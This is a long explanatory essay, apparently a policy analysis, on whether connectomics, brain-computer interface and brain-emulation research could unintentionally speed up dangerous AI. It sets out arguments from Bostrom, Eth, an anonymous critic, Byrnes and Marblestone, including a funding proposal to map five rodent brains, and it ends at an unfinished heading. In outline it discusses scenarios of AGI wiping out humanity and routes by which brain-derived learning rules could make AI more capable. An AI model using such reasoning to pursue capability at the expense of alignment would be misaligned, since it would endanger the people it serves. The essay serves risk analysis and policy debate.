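# Could brain research advance AI without meaning to, and should it be governed for that?

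## Background: brain maps, brain interfaces and what an unintended route to AI would be

Neuroscience is the scientific study of the nervous system. Governments, charities and companies pay for much of it because they want to understand and treat conditions such as paralysis, depression and Alzheimer's disease. The two branches that matter most here are connectomics and research on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Connectomics produces connectomes, which are maps of the connections between nerve cells in a nervous system. BCIs are devices that record from or stimulate the nervous system and link it to a computer.

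Most people in either branch are not trying to build artificial intelligence. But a brain is a working example of what AI companies want to make, and neuroscientists publish most of what they learn about it. An AI developer could therefore improve AI with a finding, a dataset, a tool or a trained person from brain research, even though the original work had no such aim. Such a use is a spillover. If more capable AI is dangerous, spillover is a risk of medical research that nobody in the hospital or laboratory has considered. Biologists who work with dangerous germs already have a procedure for judging research by what other people might do with it, and some people wonder whether brain research needs one too.

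### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron, or nerve cell, typically receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own through another branching fibre, the axon. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that makes the second cell more or less likely to fire. A single neuron can have thousands of partners, and the human brain has trillions of synapses, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), an essay by the head of Google's connectomics team and a Harvard neuroscientist.

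Synapses also strengthen, weaken or disappear with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most regard it as the physical basis of learning and memory. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present AI, are loosely similar. Simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. As far as anyone knows, the brain adjusts its synapses by different rules, and those rules are among the things an AI developer might most want to learn from it.

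### Making a connectome

Brain fibres are so thin and tightly packed that neighbouring ones blur together under an ordinary light microscope, so most teams use electron microscopes. Some cut the tissue into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and photograph them one by one. Others photograph the top face of a solid block, shave that layer off and photograph the next. In expansion microscopy, a newer approach, researchers swell the tissue until visible light can resolve its parts, which also makes it easier to add molecular labels that distinguish cell types.

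*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes cutting a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 sections. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock so they could stop it before it ruined several sections in a row. Five electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.

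Software aligns the images and follows each cell from one to the next. Google's flood-filling networks start at a single pixel and identify all the other pixels that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Other programs look for synapses. Tracing errors either break one neuron into pieces or fuse two neurons into one, and people have to find and repair them by hand. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this proofreading took around 33 person-years for the brain of one female fruit fly, with the work shared among research groups, paid teams and volunteers from an online brain-tracing game. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 44 person-years for a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of a spinal cord).

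The result is a network in the mathematical sense, which lists the neurons and the number and position of the synapses from each one to every other. Researchers label each neuron with its cell type and the neurotransmitter it is predicted to release. Even a "complete" map has large gaps. In the male fly, software detected about 312 million synaptic connections, but only 40% run between two neurons that the team has identified. Most of the others end on small twigs that nobody has managed to attach to a cell. Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected only if at least five synapses join them, to exclude false detections.

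Other things are missing because electron microscopy shows only the structure of dead tissue at one moment. Jain and Lichtman list what is largely invisible in such images: the receptors that determine how a cell responds to a neurotransmitter, the ion channels that govern when it fires, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which can reconfigure a whole circuit without visibly changing its wiring. The strength of each synapse is missing too. Researchers who simulate a fly brain from its map generally assume that a connection with more synapses is stronger, yet Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Their map also omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells.

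The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much these gaps can matter. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but they still lack an account that ties its genes, wiring and behaviour together.

Some teams now try to fill part of the gap by recording a brain at work before they slice it. In the study by Bae and colleagues, a mouse watched film clips while a microscope recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. Maps can also support research on learning when combined with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe a model that a team led by Columbia University built from the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain and other information. They call it the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

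### How much people have mapped

Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word "connectome" for a map of a whole nervous system, or at least a whole brain. By that standard, the largest finished connectome is that of the male fruit fly, published in *Cell* in September 2026. A first whole-brain map of a vertebrate is close to completion. The team at Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, has a draft for a six-day-old zebrafish and expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years. Mapping has become faster. An earlier map of a fruit fly larva, which has a small fraction of the adult's neurons, took 12 years, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*.

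| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses in the map | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | about 300 | about 10,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Live Science |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Larval zebrafish, brain (draft) | about 140,000 | proofreading under way | Janelia |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | about 125 million | Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |
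| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | about 500 million, with only some cells proofread | Bae and colleagues |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly. Proofreaders of the female fly's brain checked about 4,200 neurons per person-year. At that rate, a human brain would take some 20 million person-years, even without allowing for the far larger size of human neurons. Better software will reduce that figure, but the volume of data is also a problem. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of cortex from a patient with epilepsy, about a millionth of a human brain, and the images filled 1.4 petabytes. The US National Institutes of Health has begun work towards mapping a whole mouse brain, which would need about an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of images.

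So for now, anything that passes from connectomics to AI has to come from insects, small fish and fragments of mammalian cortex. That could still be enough for a developer who wants one learning rule or circuit design rather than a copy of a person.

### What brain-computer interfaces record

A brain-computer interface works on a living brain and gives almost no information about its wiring. Its electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and a decoder, usually a machine-learning model, turns the pattern into the word or movement the patient intends. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes implants that penetrate the cortex from those that lie on its surface and those that sit inside a vein of the brain. Electrodes within the cortex can pick out single neurons, while those outside it mostly register the summed activity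 of many. All of these implants sample only a tiny part of the brain.

Patients use implants mainly to regain abilities lost to injury or disease. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, communicated through his implant every day for two years without researchers present. In March 2026 Chinese regulators approved a system that uses brain signals to drive an air-powered glove, which helps people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp things. The trade site 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) calls it the first invasive brain-computer interface anywhere to win approval for sale, and counts 12 commercial prescriptions so far. Implants can also deliver stimulation. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke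 patient who uses the same device to control a computer and to help recover movement.

Few patients have brain implants so far. 科技区角 reports that about 120 people in China have lived with one for more than a month. The American company Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and its competitor Synchron had 10 people with implants in November 2025. Tu finds the evidence on long-term safety fragmented, partly because the groups studied are so small. Having so few patients also means that recordings from inside the human brain are scarce for use in AI, although each patient who uses an implant at home can add thousands of hours.

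### What can pass from brain research to AI

People who worry about brain research spilling over into AI usually have an algorithm in mind. If neuroscientists discovered the rule that determines which synapses in the cortex strengthen, a programmer could write it into software without ever handling a brain. Jain and Lichtman expect wiring maps to inform AI designs this way, by revealing recurring circuit patterns and the structural basis of learning rules, and they hope the resulting systems will need less energy and data.

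AI developers can use a dataset before anyone understands it. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* trained a network on the recorded responses of the mouse whose cortex Bae and colleagues mapped. The network predicts the activity of mouse neurons, so it is neuroscience rather than an improvement in AI, but it shows that brain recordings are easy to use in machine-learning software. Medical data are accumulating as well. China plans a national centre to pool brain signals from hospitals and research institutes, and one hope is that such pooling will reduce the time each new patient needs to train a decoder.

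Tools and methods also move between the two fields, mostly from AI to neuroscience. Connectomics, for example, now depends on neural networks for tracing. Sometimes they move the other way. Jain and Lichtman list the U-Net among the tools of connectomics. Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues designed this network in 2015 to outline structures in biomedical images, and engineers later made the design a standard part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

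Finally, neuroscientists who join AI companies bring habits of thought and unpublished know-how as well as published results, and restrictions on papers or data would not affect that.

### What "unintended" means

Here, an advance in AI is "unintended" if the original work had another purpose, even if someone foresaw the advance. Jain and Lichtman name treatments for brain disorders as a primary motive for the field, and in the same essay they predict better AI. A medical or basic-science project does not become an AI project because its leaders mention this prospect, but they will find it harder to say later that the spillover was a surprise.

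The clearest case of an unintended route is medical work, as when a hospital team builds a speech implant and an AI developer finds a use for the recordings. Brain mapping funded partly to advance AI is different. The mouse cortex map came out of a programme called MICrONS, short for "Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks" (de Miguel, 2025, *Mouse brain structure and function shown on high-resolution map*). The research agency of the US intelligence services funded it hoping to improve machine learning, while many of the scientists involved wanted to understand vision. Some companies openly study brains to find algorithms for their own AI.

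The title question covers medical and basic research whose researchers and funders have aims other than AI. On a strict reading, MICrONS falls outside it, but it is still good evidence on whether brain maps help AI, because a map's usefulness to AI does not depend on who paid for it or why. Companies looking for brain algorithms are relevant as recipients of other people's research. Google's connectomics team is hard to classify because its members work at one of the largest AI companies but state scientific and medical aims and release their maps to everyone.

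Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone else could use to do harm. In a dual-use review, a funder or research institution examines a project, often before it starts, and asks what others could do with the results. Reviewers can then request changes to the experiments, limit what the team publishes or withhold funding. The practice developed around research on dangerous germs, and US policy calls the most worrying part of that work "dual-use research of concern". This kind of review appeals to people worried about AI because it also covers research done without bad intent, such as a study of memory loss that happens to turn up a powerful learning rule. Ethical discussion within connectomics has tended to focus on other issues. Jain and Lichtman raise privacy, data ownership, stigma from crude diagnoses and the misuse of brain technologies, and they count better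 AI among the benefits.

People who disagree about applying such a review to brain research may disagree about any of four questions. The first is whether brain research has helped AI, or whether engineers found their methods mostly by themselves and mentioned neurons afterwards. The second is whether it will help from now on. The past is an uncertain guide to that, because whole-brain maps and years-long implant recordings are new, and because AI has advanced so much without them that it may not need them. The third is whether ideas from the brain might bring dangerous systems sooner, or might lead to systems that people can understand and control more easily. The fourth is whether a review could catch the danger. Someone convinced of the danger still has to show that a panel reading a proposal about fly vision or a speech implant could tell which results would matter to AI, and could hold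 them back without giving up treatments that patients need.

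## The view that brain research could hasten dangerous AI

The best-known arguments for this view concern whole brain emulation rather than medicine. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The worry is that what researchers learn while trying to build one could hasten dangerous AI, even though an emulation itself may seem safe because it would start out with a person's values. Medical and basic neuroscientists want much of the same knowledge, so their work raises the same concern.

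### Technology coupling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares emulation with two other routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In the first, which he calls synthetic AI, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. In the second, brain-like AI (Bostrom's term is "neuromorphic"), they borrow principles and circuits from the brain without copying any individual brain.

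Bostrom expects brain-like AI to be the least safe of the three, though he allows that some synthetic designs would be worse than some brain-like ones. One reason is that people can copy things they do not understand. He likens this to copying a classmate's exam answers instead of working them out, in an article for The Conversation from the same year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. The other reason is that a program using the cortex's learning rule would have no human motives unless somebody added them, whereas a good emulation of a kind person would presumably be kind.

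Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either as a necessary step beforehand or as an obvious step afterwards. He suspects that brain emulation and brain-like AI are coupled. In principle, a team could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks, using good models of its small parts, such as each type of neuron, and a map of how they connect. But in collecting these, the team would also develop much better models of networks in the cortex. It might learn how the brain holds structured information in working memory, or whether the cortex repeats one standard unit and how such units learn. Programmers could use those findings to build brain-like AI years before anyone had emulated a person.

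Because of this coupling, funding the technology with the best outcome can be the wrong policy. Suppose emulation is the best outcome, synthetic AI the next best and brain-like AI the worst. Funding emulation may produce brain-like AI instead, so it could be better to fund synthetic AI and get the second-best outcome. Bostrom raises this as a complication for differential technology development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

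Bostrom also calls the strength of the coupling debatable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, warns that such long chains of detailed reasoning can be brittle, and one link looks weaker now than it did in 2014. Bostrom was comparing brain-like AI with a synthetic AI whose designers might prove theorems about how it would behave. Companies have since built trained neural networks instead, and their developers cannot explain most of what happens inside them. Brain-like AI might be no harder to understand than these networks. The concern about timing has held up better, because people would still have less time to learn how to control AI if ideas from the brain made it more capable sooner.

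### The order of discoveries

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, plots the expected safety of the three routes against their similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, with synthetic AI at the left. As designs become more brain-like, they get messier and it becomes harder to give them the values their makers intend, so safety falls. Designs very close to a real brain begin to include human values such as compassion, and safety rises above that of synthetic AI. The curve illustrates Eth's reasoning and isn't based on measurements, but it shows why a partial copy of a brain could be less safe than either a complete copy or none.

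Bostrom doubts that developing emulation first would be safer overall, because people would still have to survive the later arrival of synthetic AI, which he expects to be more powerful. Eth thinks emulated researchers would be the best people to handle that arrival, since they could think much faster than the rest of us. An emulation needs enormous detail, including chemical events inside synapses in a living brain. Brain-like AI might need only a few general principles, and programmers could fill gaps in the neuroscience with algorithms of their own. To favour emulation over brain-like AI, Eth therefore wants faster work on nanoscale neural probes, which are hypothetical sensors small enough to record activity inside living cells. Eth thinks it would be bad for neuroscience to advance far ahead of the probes.

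The probes would also help brain-like AI get ahead of synthetic AI. Eth responds that emulation and brain-like AI depend on similar science, so they would probably arrive close together, with a longer gap between them and synthetic AI. If the probes sped up emulation by three years relative to brain-like AI, that would therefore be more likely to change which came first than a three-year gain for brain-like AI over synthetic AI.

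That reasoning is less convincing now. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, whole brain emulation will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, if it comes at all. If so, better probes are unlikely to make emulation arrive first, but the risk that they help people build brain-like AI remains.

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg had argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk of emulation probably depends on the order of the research leading to it. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they also thought it would be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. Like Eth, then, they preferred the details to come before the theory. Medical and basic neuroscience mostly works in the opposite order. Researchers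 studying memory loss, for example, want to know how memory works, and a complete scan that nobody can interpret would not help them.

Even so, Eth opposes trying to slow neuroscience down. Far more people work on the risky technologies than on the safeguards, so one extra person achieves more by working on the safeguards. Too many people have an interest in neuroscience for a slowdown to be likely, and calling for one could lead researchers to dismiss every safety concern as alarmism. Any researchers who did heed the call would be the cautious ones, so the work would be left to careless people.

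### The argument from partial emulations

In 2026 a critic of emulation research went further than Bostrom or Eth, in an essay that circulated among people concerned about AI risk. The critic believes AGI would most likely wipe out humanity and would welcome a true human emulation, because such a person could think fast, improve their own mind and perhaps prevent the disaster. The objection is to the research that would have to come first:

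1. Before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers will be able to make partial emulations.
2. AI developers can use partial emulations to make AI more capable.
3. Getting from partial emulations to a whole one is very hard, so most projects that make progress will stop partway.
4. The harm is therefore early and likely, while the benefit is late and unlikely.

A partial brain emulation is software that reproduces some useful part of what a brain does but not the whole, or the knowledge needed to write such software. The software need not talk or think. The critic would count a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and the methods for making one, as partial emulations.

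The strongest step in the argument is the first, that brain research will yield partial results well before a complete emulation. Progress is likely to be uneven because some parts of the brain lie deeper than others, some work over milliseconds and others over days, and some cell types are rare. Brain mapping has so far produced results gradually rather than all at once at the end. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), which comes from within the field, supports the critic on this point. Its plan begins with roundworms, zebrafish and fruit flies, partly to find out which biological details an emulation needs, which nobody yet knows. It also describes a lasting gap between how well researchers can map a brain's structure and how well they can record its activity. If the work goes to plan, it will produce partial emulations for years.

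The critic's second step starts from the premise that people want a human emulation because it could do something important that existing AI cannot. If so, a team close to success has given a computer an ability that AI companies' systems lack, and some usable part of that ability must have existed earlier. AI companies are good at finding uses for such partial abilities, and at least one, Flourish, is already looking for the brain's core algorithm. The critic sees a precedent in AI safety research, where people published ideas about how intelligent systems work in order to make them safe, but in the critic's view mainly helped make them more capable.

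This step is the most open to doubt. An emulated human might be special because other people could trust them, in which case the parts would contain little that an AI company wants. Or the ability might appear only when the parts work together. A perfect model of a neuron might do little to help someone build a better chatbot, just as a perfect model of a transistor does little to help someone write a word processor.

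On the third step, the critic points out that an emulation has to include a lot to be humane as well as clever. Leaving out any of many details could produce a mind that solves problems but lacks some ordinary human feeling or restraint. Competence is easier to reach than full humanness, so a project is likely to pass through a stage when its software is useful but not yet a person. The critic estimates that solving "anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems" would be quite bad.

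Readers of the essay raised two objections that bear on the whole argument. The first was that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from emulation. They will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research, in which case nobody will be able to exploit the spillover from emulation. The critic answered that a ban would be hard to maintain if people kept discovering powerful algorithms that need little computing power, and that emulation research could lead to such discoveries. That is a fair answer, but it implies that most of the danger would arise during a pause in AI development. While AI companies are still advancing quickly by other means, a partial emulation adds to the danger only if it gives them something they would not soon have found themselves.

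The other objection was that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse could never take over the world. The critic worries about what somebody else might do with the emulated mouse, such as enlarging its cortex many times over and training the result. Nobody knows whether that would work, because nobody has emulated a mouse's cortex even at its normal size.

### Four proposed ways around the problem

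Some defenders of brain emulation hope to achieve it without producing dangerous partial results, or think it is closer than it looks. The critic discusses four such proposals.

Researchers might use machine learning to fill in what they cannot measure. They would train the unknown parts of a brain model until the whole model matched recordings or behaviour, as researchers have already done with models of parts of the fly brain. The critic replies that it is easier for training to find something that works than to find what the brain actually does. The resulting model might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then drift, as its artificial learning rules changed it in ways a human mind would not change. AI developers would also learn from it how to combine parts modelled on the brain with trained parts.

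This is convincing for models trained to perform tasks, but less so for models fitted closely to biology. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls for methods that infer how a cell functions from its structure and molecules, and there has been some success with this. In one area of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But strength is only one electrical property, and much else would remain to be inferred. Another difficulty for the critic is that an AI developer who relies more on machine learning has gained less from the brain.

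The second proposal is to copy the brain without understanding it. If a machine could record every atom and a computer could run the result, nobody would need to learn the brain's algorithms. The critic grants that this is coherent but doubts that anyone could do it. A real team would have to test small emulations and simplify them, and both steps involve learning how the parts work. A machine able to copy a whole brain could also copy just a piece of cortex.

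One reader said that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed when it simulates a chip transistor by transistor. A blind copy of a brain would be far slower. That supports the critic's claim that copying alone will not produce an emulation, but it also means that a blindly copied piece of cortex would be far too slow to interest an AI company. The research therefore becomes risky only when researchers understand a circuit well enough to say what it computes.

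A third suggestion is to do everything inside one secret, well-funded project and release nothing until it succeeds. The critic thinks a project this large and long would leak. People change jobs and take methods with them, and even a rumour that something is possible can prompt others to work it out. Current brain mapping supports this view, since a secret project probably couldn't recruit proofreaders as widely as the fly mappers did. Secrecy is hardly an option for medical research, because doctors cannot use or check a treatment that nobody has published.

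The last proposal is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slow molecular changes, on the theory that the slow changes contain the dangerous learning algorithms. The critic replies that such an emulation could not form new concepts or lasting memories. In the critic's view, it might be accurate for a second or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes, and would be about as useful as a present-day language model. A reader asked how long each copy would have to stay accurate for many copies together to solve the problem of AI risk. The critic was quite sceptical that thirty minutes would be enough, but thought five or ten hours might be and a month probably would be.

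If an electrical-only emulation adds little to what language models can do, the critic has to concede that some partial emulations are fairly harmless and that the range from 5% to 95% is too wide. The danger comes mainly from whatever lets a brain learn and come up with new ideas. Implants that turn brain signals into words or movements are safer by this standard, because they record fast electrical activity and not the slow molecular changes. A static wiring map is harder to classify, because it does not show learning as it happens but may contain clues to the rules of learning.

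### An example with numbers

The conclusion depends heavily on two probabilities that nobody knows. For a project advanced enough to produce usable partial emulations, these are the chance *s* that it goes on to full success and the chance *u* that AI developers use the partial results in a way that brings dangerous AI closer. If full success is worth 100 units and such use does 20 units of harm (both numbers are invented), the expected value is 100*s* − 20*u*.

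| Chance of full success (*s*) | Chance of uptake (*u*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| 2% | 5% | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| 20% | 50% | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| 20% | 5% | 20 − 1 = +19 |

The project breaks even when *s* is one fifth of *u*. The critic's position corresponds to the top row, where success is rare and developers readily use what they find. If success is ten times more likely, the same project looks good. It also looks slightly good if success stays rare but partial results are hard to use, a possibility the critic lists among the ways the essay could be wrong.

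The order of events also matters. If uptake causes disaster before the emulation is ready, the benefit comes only if there is no uptake. The formula becomes 100*s*(1 − *u*) − 20*u*, and the third row falls from +10 to 0.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, gives reasons to lower both sides of the sum. It argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and are not obviously more trustworthy. It roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points (0.003 of a percentage point) per billion dollars, with nearly all of that reduction coming from a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. That makes full success worth much less than 100. But if even whole emulations cannot compete, AI companies have little reason to want partial ones, so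 *u* should fall too. The exception is a learning rule, which a company could build into its own AI without running an emulation.

### What follows for ordinary neuroscience

The critic does not extend the conclusion to brain research in general. The critic thinks emulation is so difficult that the normal course of neuroscience is "fairly unlikely" to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. AI seems to have taken little from neuroscience so far, which the critic likewise attributes to neuroscientists not having got very far yet. In discussion with readers, the critic opposed only work that makes the brain's algorithms noticeably less obscure, and was willing to consider trade-offs for brain-computer interfaces. The critic was unsure about connectomics. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks some of it would make AI safer.

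Medical research also produces benefits earlier than an emulation project does. The fourth step of the argument relies on the fact that a half-finished emulation saves nobody, but incomplete knowledge of the brain is routinely enough to treat patients. A speech implant, for example, works even though its designers cannot explain how the cortex produces language. So even if a medical project carried the same risk as an emulation project, it would have benefits to weigh against that risk from the start.

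Still, "fairly unlikely" may not reassure someone who accepts the critic's view of the stakes. If 100 units stand for the lives of all eight billion people alive, a loss of 20 units is 1.6 billion lives. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that would have an expected loss of 1,600 lives, which a trial of a speech implant would be unlikely to offset. If AI is advancing so fast that a brain-derived idea would change little, the loss from its uptake might be a thousandth as large, and the grant's expected loss falls to between one and two lives. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer, so this calculation cannot justify either restricting a medical project or dismissing the concern about it.

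The critic offers little help in telling risky projects from safe ones. The critic defines emulation research as any research that contributes to our ability to reproduce in software the structure that makes people intelligent. A study of memory loss that uncovered how the cortex learns would qualify, even if the researchers never intended to contribute to emulation. The critic also admits to being much more confident that a successful emulation project would produce something dangerous along the way than that any particular kind of research would. A funder who screened grants for the word "emulation" would catch a few openly ambitious projects but miss the memory study.

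## The view that brain research could make AI safer

Some people who worry about AI as much as the critic does want brain mapping to go faster. The fullest case comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that better connectomics would help alignment (giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) more than capability (how much the system can do). He divides the brain into two kinds of circuit, and his argument depends on what a wiring map would reveal about each.

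### Learning circuits and drive circuits

The learning circuits include the cortex and the striatum. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes describes them as learning algorithms that start from random settings and improve with experience. The drive circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, follow rules set by the genes. They make pain bad, and they make food good when an animal is hungry. Byrnes thinks they are also the source of compassion, spite and the sense of justice.

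The closest parallel in AI is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. A formula called the reward function computes the score. In Byrnes's view, the drive circuits are the brain's reward function, and the learning circuits work out how to get more reward.

One difficulty is that people feel ashamed in front of colleagues, yet the drive circuits are too simple to recognise a colleague. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, explains Byrnes's solution in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. When something small and dark skitters towards you, the brainstem detects it with its own crude vision and makes you flinch. A group of neurons in the learning circuits learns to predict that flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. Inputs that improve the prediction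 stay connected, and the rest fade. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to activate the predictor, although no inborn circuit can process words. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, and that some connect social instincts to learned ideas such as "friend".

Some evidence supports the division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly general. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. But Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes a circuit for compassion and spite made of neuron groups that are still hypothetical.

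### What a wiring map would reveal

If the division is right, a connectome of the cortex is like a list of an artificial network's trained weights. It records what one animal has learned, but gives only indirect evidence about the animal's learning rule. Byrnes adds that neuroscientists have already published an enormous amount on the structure of the cortex, so more maps of it would add little.

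He expects the wiring of the drive circuits to be much closer to the design itself. He thinks there are hundreds of these circuits, each doing a different job in its own way. Researchers have traced few of them, mostly to understand diseases. They traced the circuits that control hunger, for example, because of obesity. A cheap connectome would cover all the drive circuits at once. People would still have to interpret it and do follow-up experiments, and the connectome would be more useful if it also showed which chemical signals each cell sends and receives.

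Marblestone shares Byrnes's enthusiasm for mapping the brain but expects it to reveal more about the cortex than Byrnes does. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he described a connectome as a huge number of extra constraints on theories of how the brain learns. It could help settle whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, or a quite different rule. The model of learning in the elephantnose fish supports his view. If Marblestone is right, the maps that reveal our social drives will also help people find the cortex's learning rule, the discovery Byrnes would most like to delay.

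Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts Byrnes's view of connectomics "a little bit".

### Why the order matters

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drive circuits first and the cortex much later. If the cortex came first, people would have algorithms capable of AGI and might want to give them compassion, but wouldn't know how. He thinks neuroscience is heading toward that order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning circuits. The cortex may also be easier to understand, since its structure is much the same throughout.

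He also wants understanding of the cortex to come later in absolute terms, to leave more time for alignment research. He considered other effects of delay, such as changes in geopolitics, computer security and chip supply, but none changed his view much in either direction.

This is an argument for differential technology development, and it depends on how much mapping would speed up understanding of the cortex compared with the drive circuits. Suppose, using invented dates, that without new maps researchers would understand the cortex in 2045 and the drive circuits in 2060. A mapping programme that brought these dates forward to 2044 and 2046 would cut the dangerous gap from fifteen years to two, but leave one year less to prepare. If the programme instead brought them forward to 2035 and 2046, the gap would be eleven years and there would be ten fewer years to prepare. Byrnes's case depends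 on mapping having an effect roughly like the first, and nobody has measured how much a map speeds up either kind of understanding.

This view also assumes that brain-like AI will matter. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and they have improved enormously since. Marblestone concedes in his essay that if language models can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. But in that case, learning how the cortex works would probably also do less harm.

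Even a perfect account of human social drives might not transfer to a machine. One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that people seem to be kind to others in proportion to how similar those others are to them, and that nobody is kind to microbes. An AI with the same drives might be kind mainly to other AIs. Engineers would have to change whom the drives apply to, and a map of the brain's wiring doesn't show how to do that.

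### A proposal to map five brains

In 2025 Marblestone and Andrew Payne asked the US Congress to pay for maps of this kind. Their proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would give $150 million over five years to a temporary non-profit with its own engineers. About $50 million would buy equipment, and the rest would cover staff, materials and computing. Payne leads E11 Bio, which is developing the mapping method the programme would use, and Convergent Research founded E11, so both men know the technology well and have a stake in it.

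The non-profit would map the whole brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing the five brains could show which circuits vary with social behaviour. Byrnes would rather have human data, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

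The facility would map a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse brain in the second. In the third year, the staff would label the reward circuits and release a viewer that any AI laboratory could query. In the fourth, the facility would map three more species and hold a public event where alignment researchers could search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour. It would open to outside users at cost in the fifth year.

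At the end of 2025, Marblestone told Patel that who would pay for mapping on this scale was still undecided. Philanthropists had funded E11 so far, and the National Science Foundation had just invited bids for "Tech Labs", one of which might map a mouse brain. E11 has made progress with its method, which gives each neuron its own combination of proteins and uses antibodies to stain them in different colours. This makes it easier for software to follow a cell from one image to the next.

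### Whether drives also make AI more capable

The case for mapping drive circuits is weaker if those circuits are one reason people are so intelligent, and Marblestone suspects they are. He told Patel that AI developers have mostly trained their systems on mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have given different parts of the brain many specific training signals that switch on at different ages. That might help explain how people learn from so much less data than a language model does. A company that found those signals could use them to build an AI that learns faster, but leave out the ones that make people kind.

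Marblestone answers, crediting Byrnes, that a machine needs far fewer drives to be intelligent than to be good. Curiosity and some interest in other agents might be enough for intelligence, and a system that starts as a language model may need even less. If so, most of the detail in a map of the brain's drives would matter only for alignment.

That is plausible, but it also means that capability researchers could finish first. If cleverness depends on a few simple drives and goodness on many intricate ones, a company could copy curiosity from a published map long before anyone understood how compassion works. Byrnes's argument compares the drive circuits as a whole with the cortex and doesn't address this difference among them.

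The IFP proposal also presents better AI as a benefit. It suggests using the maps as a wiring template for energy-efficient chips, and it schedules a final-year workshop with defence, intelligence and health agencies to plan medical and brain-inspired computing spin-offs. A funder who wanted only the safety benefit would have to remove those parts.

### Whether a funder can buy one map without the other

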